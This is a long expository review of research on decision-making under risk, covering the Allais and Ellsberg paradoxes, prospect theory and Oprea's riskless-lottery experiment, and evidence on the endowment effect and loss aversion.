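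Asking each person the same question many times can avoid the problem of populations. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make 198 choices each, with 11 repetitions of every pair, and timed each choice. Since close decisions tend to be slow, the times help to separate preferences from slips. The researchers inferred a preference for the sure money only if, among the choices made within any given number of seconds, the student picked it at least as often as the gamble. They prove that when this condition holds, a wide range of models of noise imply the same preference. One student took the riskier gamble in 6 of 11 repetitions but failed the timing condition, so the researchers drew no conclusion from those choices.

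They could infer a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and between 52% and 65% preferred it after both probabilities were reduced by the same factor. One of these problems, a choice between a sure 16 francs and an 80% chance of 21 with both probabilities then divided by four, closely resembles the classic version. The Allais effect was weaker and appeared in only two of three problems. These results are the best evidence that noise does not explain everything, at least for the problems these students faced.

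Whether Allais's effects appear depends heavily on the probabilities in the problem. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, gave 2,102 people problems with 20 combinations of probabilities, a far more varied set than earlier researchers had used. Near the classic values, they found both effects, in valuations as well as choices. The common ratio effect disappeared when they scaled the probabilities down only slightly. The common consequence effect shrank as the chance of winning the top prize fell, and then reversed substantially. Across much of the range, people also tended to value a mixture that usually paid the sure sum, and occasionally gave them a gamble on the larger prize, more than either the sure sum or that gamble alone.

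So Allais's effects are probably real but limited to certain kinds of choices. That is awkward for expected utility theory, which rules them out, and for several of its rivals, which predict them everywhere, often through probability weighting. It is less awkward for the idea that people have a stable ranking, because such a ranking could have almost any shape. But the most common individual pattern accounted for only 15% of observations, and the researchers attributed about half of the variation in valuations to real differences between people and the rest to noise.

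### Choices against valuations

The dispute about Allais's problems is partly about whether to trust people's choices or their valuations. The bet experiments had suggested that people are more cautious when they choose than when they set prices. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise could account for this gap. They gathered 323 earlier experiments and 424 comparisons from the two McGranaghan studies, and in 70–80% of them more people preferred the safer option by choice than by valuation. But when the researchers allowed for differences between people and for different amounts of noise in choices and valuations, the group percentages were compatible with stable preferences in 80–90% of cases.

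Group percentages that fit stable preferences are weak evidence for them, because they don't show whether each person's choices match that person's own valuations. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked the two for each person, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of data. Contrary to expectation, choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the sets and less cautious in the other half. People tended to be more cautious in choosing when the alternative to a sure sum was a gamble with two outcomes, and more cautious in valuing when the gamble had three. The tests assume that preferences and errors are normally distributed, so the rejections could be due to that assumption being wrong.

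People can rank the same two gambles differently depending on how they state their valuations. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) asked 252 people to value pairs of gambles such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. Most valued the 2% chance of $30 more highly when they answered by naming an amount of money to be won with a 20% chance, but most valued the other gamble more highly when they answered by naming a chance of winning $30. Two other response scales each produced a different pattern across the pairs.

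Shubatt and Yang offer an explanation in which preferences are stable. They argue that people find some prices hard to compare with a gamble, and that their valuations drift towards those prices. On this view, the level of a valuation means little, but the difference between two valuations can be informative if both are equally hard to make. They judge that McGranaghan and colleagues' paired valuations meet this condition, which gives some support to the 2024 result.

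### Ellsberg's urn

People choosing between Allais's gambles are told every probability. Economists call this kind of choice risk, and use the term ambiguity when people do not know the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random and win $100 if it is a colour you bet on. Would you rather bet on red or on black? Would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

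Many people choose red, and then "black or yellow." In both cases they know their chances, which are 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. But suppose they have some probability in mind for each colour, written P. Choosing red over black implies

P(red) > P(black)

and adding P(yellow) to both sides gives

P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow)

They should therefore bet on "red or yellow." No set of probabilities fits both answers, and no utility function can reconcile them, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

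Suspicion of the experimenter does not easily explain the pattern. Someone who thinks the urn contains few black balls has good reason to bet on red, but also to bet on "red or yellow" afterwards. The noise argument does not carry over either, because adding yellow to both bets leaves the difference between them unchanged. One rule that does fit, and that a person could follow consistently all her life, is to judge each bet by the worst mixture the urn might contain. At worst, black has no chance of winning and "red or yellow" has only 30 in 90, so the rule selects red and "black or yellow".

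A later finding better fits the idea that people construct their preferences. In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students how much they would pay to bet on a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls, a bag with an unknown mixture, or both. Students who priced both bets offered about $24 for the known bag and $15 for the unknown one. Students who priced only one offered about $18, whichever bag it was. Their dislike of ambiguity seems to have depended on comparing the unknown bag with a less ambiguous one. Comparison also changed how people valued Hsee's dictionary, whose torn cover mattered less beside a shorter dictionary.

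### Do people stand by their choices?

Savage regarded his own first answer to Allais's problem as a mistake. If most people agreed with him once they understood the axiom, the problem would show that people reason badly about gambles, not that they want something the theory forbids.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave a small group of students the Allais and Ellsberg problems, showed them an argument for Savage's axiom and an argument against it, and let them choose again. Roughly six in ten violated the axiom in Allais's problem at first, and slightly more did afterwards. Few students changed their minds, and the changes did not favour the axiom.

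Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They presented several axioms as rules, and participants could let a rule determine some of their paid decisions. Most participants wanted the rules, and few wanted the contrary rules included as a check. The participants then chose between gambles, and when their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict alone. Across all the axioms, they changed their choices to follow the rule in roughly half of the conflicts, far more often than they gave up the rule.

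Differences in procedure may explain the results. Slovic and Tversky's students read Allais's argument, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed the rule in the abstract and may have wanted to look consistent. But dropping the rule would have made them just as consistent. It seems likely that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards and that many others are not. Even when people revise a choice after seeing an axiom, the evidence is ambiguous, because the axiom may have corrected an error in reporting a preference or supplied a new consideration from which to construct one.

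Other ways of identifying mistakes do not resolve the question. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three of them in experiments on risky choice: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they were, and checking whether the same patterns appeared in related problems with an objectively right answer. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

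## Prospect theory and the experiment with riskless lotteries

Prospect theory is the best-known rival to expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky published it in 1979, in the same article as their version of Allais's problem. In prospect theory, people still weight the value of each outcome and add up the results, but they value gains and losses instead of final wealth, and the weights differ from the probabilities. The theory accounts well for the average results of many experiments. But in 2024 an experiment found the theory's most distinctive pattern in people's valuations of sure payments, which started a dispute about whether the pattern reflects attitudes to risk or difficulty with the task.

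### Values and weights

People judge gains and losses against a reference point, usually what they have now, though it may be what they expected to have. A value function, v, gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. In the 1992 version of the theory, with the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's participants, it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponents are below one, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. Going from $100 to $200 feels like a bigger improvement than going from $1,100 to $1,200, and the same holds for losses. The 2.25 is λ, which measures the strength of loss aversion, though later estimates vary widely.

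The weight on a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities. When γ is 0.61, raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 5% adds 0.13 to its weight, raising it from 45% to 50% adds only 0.025, and raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.21. People with these weights respond strongly when an outcome becomes possible or certain, and too little to changes in probability in between.

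In a gamble with a 5% chance of $100, the prize has a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and the probability has a weight of 0.132, so the gamble is worth 7.57. Its certainty equivalent is 7.57^(1/0.88), or about $10, twice its average payoff of $5.

The same numbers reproduce the choices in Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, compared with 1 for certainty, so the sure 3,000 beats the gamble on 4,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, the 20% chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.26 and the 25% chance of 3,000 has a weight of 0.29. These weights are close enough that the gamble on 4,000 becomes the better option.

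### What changed in 1992

In the 1979 version, people weight each outcome's probability separately. This causes trouble when a gamble has several similar prizes. A ticket that offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99 is plainly worse than a 10% chance of $100. But a person who gave each 5% chance a weight of 0.13 would value the ticket at about $22 and the 10% chance at about $15, because she would exaggerate two small chances instead of one. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with such cases by assuming that people first edit the options and discard any that are obviously inferior.

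The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, removes the problem by applying the weighting function to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The $100 prize on the ticket gets a weight of w(0.05), or 0.13, and the $99 prize gets w(0.10) minus w(0.05), or 0.05. The ticket is now worth a few cents less than the simple gamble, as it should be. The new version also allows any number of outcomes, uses different weights for gains and losses, and covers gambles with unknown probabilities, such as bets on Ellsberg's urn.

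### The fourfold pattern

Let c be the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning $100. Then c^0.88 must equal w(p) × 100^0.88, which gives

c = 100 × w(p)^(1/0.88)

For losses, both sides are multiplied by −2.25, which cancels out, so the formula is the same except that the weights come from the loss function. (Loss aversion matters only when a gamble mixes gains with losses.) With the 1992 estimates, the formula gives these sums:

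| Probability | Winning $100 | Losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Worth $10, average $5: risk-seeking | As bad as losing $8, average $5: risk-averse |
| 95% | Worth $77, average $95: risk-averse | As bad as losing $83, average $95: risk-seeking |

Prospect theory's weighting function makes people pay too much at low probabilities and too little at high ones, whether they are paying for a possible gain or to escape a possible loss. Paying too much is risk-seeking for gains but risk-averse for losses, so attitudes to risk reverse between gains and losses as well as between low and high probabilities. This fourfold pattern would explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

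### How well the theory holds up

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put questions from the 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were smaller. The questions involved choices between hypothetical gambles, so the results show that the choice patterns are widespread but provide little evidence about the size of the parameters.

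In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) collected 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers. The averages have the shape the theory predicts. Sensitivity to probability (γ, or its near equivalent in other weighting functions) averaged 0.68, and they estimated a probability of about 99% that a comparable future study would find a value below 1. The curvature of the value function for gains averaged 0.33, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.67, compared with the 0.88 found in 1992.

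The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Imai and colleagues recorded where each study took place, who took part, whether the money was real, and which formulas the analysts used. Together, these features explained about half of the variation between studies in curvature, but only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to probability (γ). The best single predictor was the method of measurement. Many experimenters use a price list, on which people choose repeatedly between one gamble and a rising sure sum. Sensitivity was 0.17 lower in studies that used such lists than in studies that used separate choices between two options.

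The studies differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the lists caused the difference. But Imai and colleagues cite an experiment that presented identical choices in both formats, and its results suggest that the lists were the cause. If so, procedure invariance fails for prospect theory's own parameters, since the theory has no term for how the choices are presented.

### A lottery without risk

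Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked whether the fourfold pattern requires any risk. He showed people 100 boxes, of which, for example, ten contained $25 and ninety contained nothing. He then paid them by one of two rules:

- Lottery: a computer opens one box at random and pays what is in it. This is a 10% chance of $25.
- Mirror: the computer opens all the boxes, adds up the contents and divides by 100. This is 10% of $25, or $2.50 for certain.

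Participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors on price lists, in random order. How much a person values a lottery may depend on her taste for risk, but a mirror is a sum of money described in a roundabout way. Anyone who values a $2.50 mirror at more or less than $2.50 is making a mistake.

The 184 people in the main experiment made such mistakes very often, and their mistakes followed the fourfold pattern. They overvalued mirrors in which 10 or 25 boxes held $25 and undervalued those in which 75 or 90 did. With losses, the errors went the other way. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

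Participants also seemed loss-averse when they could not lose. In one task, half the boxes held a loss of $10 and half a gain, and participants said how large the gain had to be before they preferred the boxes to nothing. With a gain of $14, the mirror paid $2 for certain, yet many people required a larger gain. This apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

The same individuals tended to deviate in both tasks (a correlation of 0.62), which suggests that the similar averages had a common cause. About 82% of participants showed the overall pattern in mirrors, and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone. Three quarters said they had approached both tasks in the same or nearly the same way.

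Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of putting a value on something described in pieces. It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose someone has only a vague idea of what the boxes are worth and shifts her answer a fifth of the way towards the middle of the range, $12.50. She values the $2.50 mirror at $4.50 and the $22.50 mirror at $20.50. If she does the same with losses, she produces all four parts of the pattern without any attitude to risk. (Several theories of noisy perception derive a similar shift from the way people process numbers.)

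Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to cause the pattern, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea thinks people avoid the effort of even setting up the problem. The pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or doubted their own answers. Among university students playing for five times as much money, it was weaker in both tasks and 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

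Valuations also depended on how Oprea elicited them. Replacing the price lists with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. He claims only that valuations of lotteries are a poor guide to people's attitudes to risk, not that people have no such attitudes.

### Did participants understand the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data in 2025 and reached a different conclusion, which Simonsohn summarized on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before each part of the experiment, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how the boxes paid, and about 75% got at least one wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly the amount they paid out and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

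The critics also found that 21% of participants had at least once valued a strictly worse option more highly, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments of this type. Some people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which is enough to create the pattern on a price list. Most random answers are too high for the $2.50 mirror, because the right answer is near the bottom of the list, and too low for the $22.50 mirror, because the right answer is near the top. Carelessness could also explain why the same people erred in both tasks.

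In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the result depends on using medians. In the group with no wrong answers, the mean valuations of mirrors still follow the fourfold pattern, and about 75% of the errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains about as strong in this group.

Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries. He therefore thinks wrong answers mostly reflect low effort, which is part of his own explanation.

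Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends using medians. For most mirrors, the median was identical across 150 random resamplings of the data. Only about 3% of people valued the $2.50 mirror close to the mean. He now thinks the share of people who show an effect is more informative than either the median or the mean.

The median and the mean are both correct here. The median reflects the typical participant who passed the quiz and knew what a mirror was worth, while the mean also reflects the minority who got it wrong, mostly in the same direction. Careless answers would also produce errors in that direction, so the direction doesn't settle much. Oprea and his critics agree that some people value these boxes without much thought and that this can look like prospect theory. They disagree about how common this was in the older experiments, and the contrast between 21% and 3% is good evidence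 that it was less common.

Separate choices are a better test because random answers pull them towards an even split rather than the fourfold pattern. The evidence from them is mixed. Wu asked people to choose between a sure sum and either a lottery or a mirror, and found that they treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over the two were nearly identical.

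### Would the result count against prospect theory?

The economist Peter Wakker accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but rejects what Oprea infers from it. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception. They compared money with brightness, loudness and temperature, which people also judge by changes from a level they are used to. They also drew some of their support for the value function from studies without risk. If they were right, one would expect to find the same pattern in mirrors.

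Kahneman and Tversky did not think the pattern was rational. They wrote in 1979 that these departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences." Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference." Oprea uses it for the ranking that truly serves a person's interests, whereas most economists use it for the ranking her choices reveal. If a person overvalues small chances because they are hard to judge, she prefers long shots in the usual sense but not in Oprea's.

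Wakker is right that mirrors do not refute prospect theory as a description of what people do. But the result would matter to anyone who uses the theory to decide what people want. If a woman pays $10 for a 5% chance of $100, an adviser should respect her choice if she enjoys long shots, but help her if she can't work out what the chance is worth. The approach Wakker developed with colleagues in 2001 also treats the biases as errors, since it estimates them with prospect theory and then removes them from people's answers.

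### Three ways to look for mistakes

In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of identifying mistakes. One, which Oprea had used, is to look for the same pattern in a riskless task. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the problems and $1 below it in the rest, so a person who didn't care about risk would take it half the time. Other problems cut the probabilities of both payoffs to a fifth of their original values, to look for the common ratio effect. In riskless versions, both options paid a fixed amount, but participants had to work out at least one of the amounts from a formula.

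One way to find mistakes is to check whether people understand their options. In part of the main experiment, participants filled in a table of the chances and payments before each choice. They took the sure sum 75% of the time when their tables were correct and 67% when they were not, and the common ratio effect was also larger with correct tables. By this test, neither caution nor the common ratio effect is a mistake, but the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless problems, where the researchers knew the right answer.

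Another way is to ask people how confident they are. When participants rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the sure sum 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise, and the common ratio effect reversed. These results suggest that the people who gamble are the ones making mistakes only if low confidence reflects doubt about the decision itself. The researchers then asked 600 new participants why they were less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly, which is a doubt about luck. The main reason implied a poor decision, such as not having thought carefully about what they wanted, for only 22%.

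Oprea's method produced yet another result. When participants filled in the tables only after making all their choices, the riskless problems produced patterns much like the risky ones, which would mean that both caution and the common ratio effect are mistakes. This table shows that the patterns were less alike when people understood the task better. The last two rows come from a later experiment with 1,200 people in which, as in Oprea's design, the riskless options looked the same as the risky ones.

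| Participants | Took sure sum, risky | Common ratio effect, risky | Took "sure" sum, riskless | Common ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Tables before choosing | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Some quiz errors | 75% | 10 points | 58% | 4 points |
| No quiz errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

Much of the resemblance came from participants who mistook a riskless option for a gamble, as the varying payments they wrote down for it show. In those cases they took the "sure" sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless problems. They were apparently applying their ordinary caution to a risk that wasn't there, which is no evidence that the caution itself is a mistake. A smaller part seems to come from people who distrusted their own arithmetic and avoided options that required it.

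These results also bear on Oprea's claim that quiz errors mostly reveal low effort. If lazy shortcuts caused the usual patterns, people with no quiz errors should have shown weaker patterns in the risky problems, but theirs were somewhat stronger. In Oprea's data, however, people with more quiz errors did deviate more in lotteries. The results may differ because Bernheim and colleagues studied choices between two options, while Oprea studied valuations, where carelessness can itself produce the fourfold pattern. That would fit the lower sensitivity to probability that Imai and colleagues found in studies with price lists. It would also mean that researchers who measure probability weighting with prices rather than choices are more likely to be measuring mistakes.

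## Coffee mugs: the endowment effect and loss aversion

Loss aversion should affect ordinary trades as well as gambles. If giving up a possession counts as a loss, people will ask more for a thing they own than they would have paid to get it. The economist Richard Thaler named this pattern the endowment effect in 1980. Experimenters have since found many times that the least people will accept for an item exceeds the most they will pay for it, often by a factor of two or more. They disagree about whether loss aversion is the reason, and some doubt that people are generally loss-averse at all.

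### The mug markets

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran a series of markets with 44 students at Cornell University. In the first three markets, the students traded tokens that each of them could redeem for a different amount of cash. The researchers expected 11 trades in each market, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

The researchers then gave a $6 coffee mug to every other student and ran four more markets under the same rules. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. Seating had nothing to do with how much students liked mugs, so the researchers again expected about 11 of the 22 mugs to pass to students who valued them more. The four markets produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75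 in the first market and $2.25 in the rest. Kahneman and his co-authors saw no sign that students learned to close the gap, although in a later class the ratio of selling to buying prices fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five markets.

The tokens help rule out confusion about the rules and dislike of trading as explanations, because either would have reduced token trading too. To check that students weren't trying to influence the market price, the researchers had another 59 people trade at a randomly drawn price, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price $2.25.

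In a further experiment, they divided 77 students into sellers, buyers and "choosers." The choosers had no mug and, for each price on a list, chose between receiving a mug and receiving that amount of money. A seller faces the same decision, since she also goes home with either a mug or the money. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from reluctance to sell.

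Jack Knetsch had found a similar effect in 1989 without using money. He gave one class mugs and later offered to exchange them for Swiss chocolate bars. He gave a second class the chocolate and later offered mugs in exchange, and he let a third class choose freely. Of the students who started with a mug, 89% kept it, while only 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug. In the class that chose freely, 56% took a mug. So whether most students preferred mugs to chocolate depended on which they had first.

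These results are hard to reconcile with a single ranking of mugs, chocolate and money. They are easier to reconcile with stable preferences that depend on what a person owns, because her reluctance to part with her possessions could itself be stable. Whether the endowment effect is evidence of constructed preferences depends on what causes it.

### Can training remove the gap?

In *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that participants misunderstood how experimenters elicited their prices. To prevent this, they combined the precautions that other experimenters had used separately, including anonymity, detailed training and paid practice. After 14 practice rounds with lotteries, people's buying and selling prices for mugs no longer differed significantly.

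Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs. But they found a persistent gap for the lotteries, both in their own data and in Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data. This counts against the idea that training cures a general misunderstanding, because the training should then have closed both gaps. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, an early version of their reply, Plott and Zeiler (2010) object that the lotteries were only practice and that many people were still making irrational valuations. They also found signs that buyers and sellers held different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out. They say they claimed only that the mug experiments do not support the loss aversion account, not that their procedures would remove every gap.

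In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) could not make the gap disappear even for mugs. It remained after the training, including among people who had never chosen an obviously inferior option in the practice rounds, which makes misunderstanding unlikely to be the main cause. But two laboratories did make the mug gap disappear, so it evidently depends on the procedure in ways that nobody has fully explained.

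### Paying to keep a pen

Suppose a woman values a new mug at $3, and her λ is 2. If she already owns the mug, giving it up is as bad as forgoing $6, so she won't sell for less. If she is a chooser, she is comparing two gains and will take any sum above $3. If she is a buyer, she will pay up to $3 unless spending money also counts as a loss for her, in which case each dollar counts double and she will pay only $1.50.

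She could also own the mug but have to pay to keep it. She then has to give up either the mug or some money. If spending counts as a loss, loss aversion affects both options equally and she will pay $3. If it doesn't, she will pay $6 to avoid losing the mug.

| Decision | Price if spending is a loss | Price if spending is not a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the mug | $6 | $6 |
| Choose the mug or money | $3 | $3 |
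| Buy the mug | $1.50 | $3 |
| Pay to keep the mug | $3 | $6 |

The 77 students' prices fit the right-hand column well. The median seller's price was 2.3 times the median chooser's, close to the λ of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated from gambles. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler add in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (1991) that buyers do not usually regard money spent on normal purchases as a loss. Shopkeepers do not regard selling their stock as a loss either, so the theory predicts no gap for tokens or for goods held for resale.

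In both columns, people should pay more to keep a mug than to buy one. *The Endowment Effect* (Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy, 2020) tested this prediction with pens. Some participants could buy a pen, some received one and could sell it, and others received one but then learned they would have to pay to keep it. People offered about as much to keep the pen as to buy it, and much less than sellers demanded. One possible reply is that people who suddenly have to pay for a pen stop thinking of it as theirs.

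Smitizsky and colleagues conclude that people price strategically, as buyers and sellers do in everyday life. The students in the token markets did not bluff, but this may not count against the conclusion, because they knew exactly what each token was worth to them and could easily see that bluffing would cost them money.

### Bad deals and inertia

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick propose that people dislike bad deals and judge a deal partly by the market price. Data Colada gives the example of a mug that is worth $1 to you but usually sells for $3. You won't pay more than $1 for it, but if you own it, you won't want to sell it for $1.50 either, because you would feel like a sucker.

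Weaver and Frederick tested this by showing people a box of sweets with a price tag of either $1.49 or $4.00. The higher tag raised the average selling price from $1.58 to $2.88, but raised the average buying price only from $1.20 to $1.54. If λ multiplied what the sweets were worth to people, a tag that had little effect on buying prices should have had little effect on selling prices too.

Owning something might also make people think it is better or sells for more. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues tested this in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (2020), using a water bottle that cost £6.99 in the university shop. The median seller asked £4 and the median buyer offered £1. Buyers and sellers then estimated the range of prices for water bottles, with prizes for accuracy, and their estimates were similar. In a further experiment, sellers asked for roughly what they thought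 an item of that quality should cost, while buyers offered far less.

This account also fits the choosers and the people who paid to keep a pen, since neither group was selling anything. It fits Knetsch's students less well. If swapping a mug for chocolate is a bad deal, the reverse swap should be a good one, yet most students refused whichever swap they were offered.

David Gal and Derek Rucker attribute such refusals to inertia. Collins (2019) describes one of their experiments in *The case against loss aversion*. People received either a pen or a chocolate bar, and when the experimenters offered an exchange, they tended to keep what they had. But when people had to choose actively between keeping and swapping, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins points out that asking the question this way could have changed people's reference points, though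 he finds that kind of explanation unsatisfying.

Gal connects inertia with what he calls fuzzy preferences. Someone who hasn't settled how much she likes mugs compared with chocolate has no reason to swap one for the other. Similarly, someone who is sure only that a mug is worth between $2 and $6 to her might refuse to pay more than $2 or to sell for less than $6. The gap between her buying and selling prices would then come from a partial preference of the kind described at the start, and neither price would be the true one.

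### What people expect to own

In 2006 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a version of loss aversion in which the reference point is what people expect to have. In their model, selling a mug feels like a loss only to someone who expected to keep it. This might explain why the gap depends on the procedure, since different instructions could create different expectations.

Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested the idea without giving anyone a mug or pen to start with. They treated the two goods identically except for people's expectations of owning each one. Expectations alone reproduced none of Knetsch's effect. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, reviewed the research and still thought loss aversion was the leading explanation, but suggested that people may have several reference points at once. That would make the theory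 harder to refute, because an analyst could choose whichever reference point fitted the result.

### Do loss-averse people have larger gaps?

If λ causes the gap, people who are more loss-averse about gambles should also have larger gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, using four surveys of 4,000 American adults, with real payments. They asked each person to both buy and sell lottery tickets, such as a 50% chance of winning 10,000 points (about $10). They used tickets because people's loss aversion might differ between mugs and money, whereas a single λ should determine both the gap for tickets and choices about gambles.

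In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a higher λ means a larger gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose a woman cares about gains and losses relative to her expectations as much as about the money itself. Each dollar gained then counts twice, once as money and once as a gain. If λ is 2, each dollar lost counts three times, once as money and twice as a loss. She will pay up to $4 for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $10, because a net gain of $6 and a loss of $4 both count as 12. If λ is 3, she will pay only $3.33. In both cases, she will sell the ticket for as little as $5.

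The average prices look broadly consistent with the theory. People asked for 90% of a ticket's average payoff when selling and offered 68% when buying. But the gap between the two prices was almost unrelated to two measures of loss aversion, and people who were more loss-averse on another measure had smaller gaps. About 30% of people offered more for a ticket than they would accept to sell it.

More surprisingly, the price at which someone would sell a ticket was almost unrelated to the price she would pay for it (a correlation of about −0.1). Random error is a poor explanation, because Chapman and colleagues corrected for it and people answered similar questions consistently. Under the usual models, loss aversion (λ) should push the two prices in opposite directions and a taste for risk should push them in the same direction, so the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly to produce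 a correlation this close to zero. The researchers favour theories in which the gap between the prices and loss aversion have separate causes. In one of these, cautious utility, people who are unsure of a ticket's value sell only at the top of their range and buy only at the bottom, which closely resembles Gal's account of fuzzy preferences.

Other studies have found mixed results. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, two of the same researchers, had previously found that more loss-averse students at Brown University had larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues found hints of the same pattern among people who scored in the top 5–10% on a short intelligence test. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann found it among non-students in Germany, using a physical object. But Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler found no such relationship in a representative German sample. The link may exist in some groups,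 but there is little evidence for it in the broadest samples.

### How large is λ?

Estimates of λ also vary. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In 2018, Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reported a mean of 1.31, and only 6 of their 19 studies showed significant loss aversion. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) suggests that the two analyses differ because they covered different literatures, tasks and versions of prospect theory.

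A large collection of estimates can still be misleading if a common method inflates them. Many experimenters offer people a series of coin tosses with a fixed prize and various losses, and infer λ from the smallest loss that people refuse. In one such series, the prize is $100 and the possible losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100. Since no loss is larger than the prize, mistakes are much more likely to overstate a person's loss aversion than to understate it. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers would produce an average λ of 3.47.

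Zeif and Yechiam's experiments were partly a reply to Kellen Mrkva and colleagues, who had defended loss aversion in 2020 by finding it even for losses of 2 to 7 euros. Zeif and Yechiam first repeated that task in dollars, with a prize of $6 and losses mostly smaller than the prize, and 23% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When other people saw the same bet among losses ranging from $4 to $8, 51% accepted it. People seem to have judged the $6 loss partly by comparing it with the other losses, which a fixed λ doesn't allow.

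Loss aversion also depends on the size of the stakes. With balanced ranges, Zeif and Yechiam found an average λ of 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 when they were around $100. The bets were imaginary, so these figures may not apply to real losses. Gal and Rucker draw a similar conclusion from other experiments, in which people choosing between a sure $0 and an even bet showed little loss aversion unless the stakes were large. They argue that losses outweigh gains only in some contexts.

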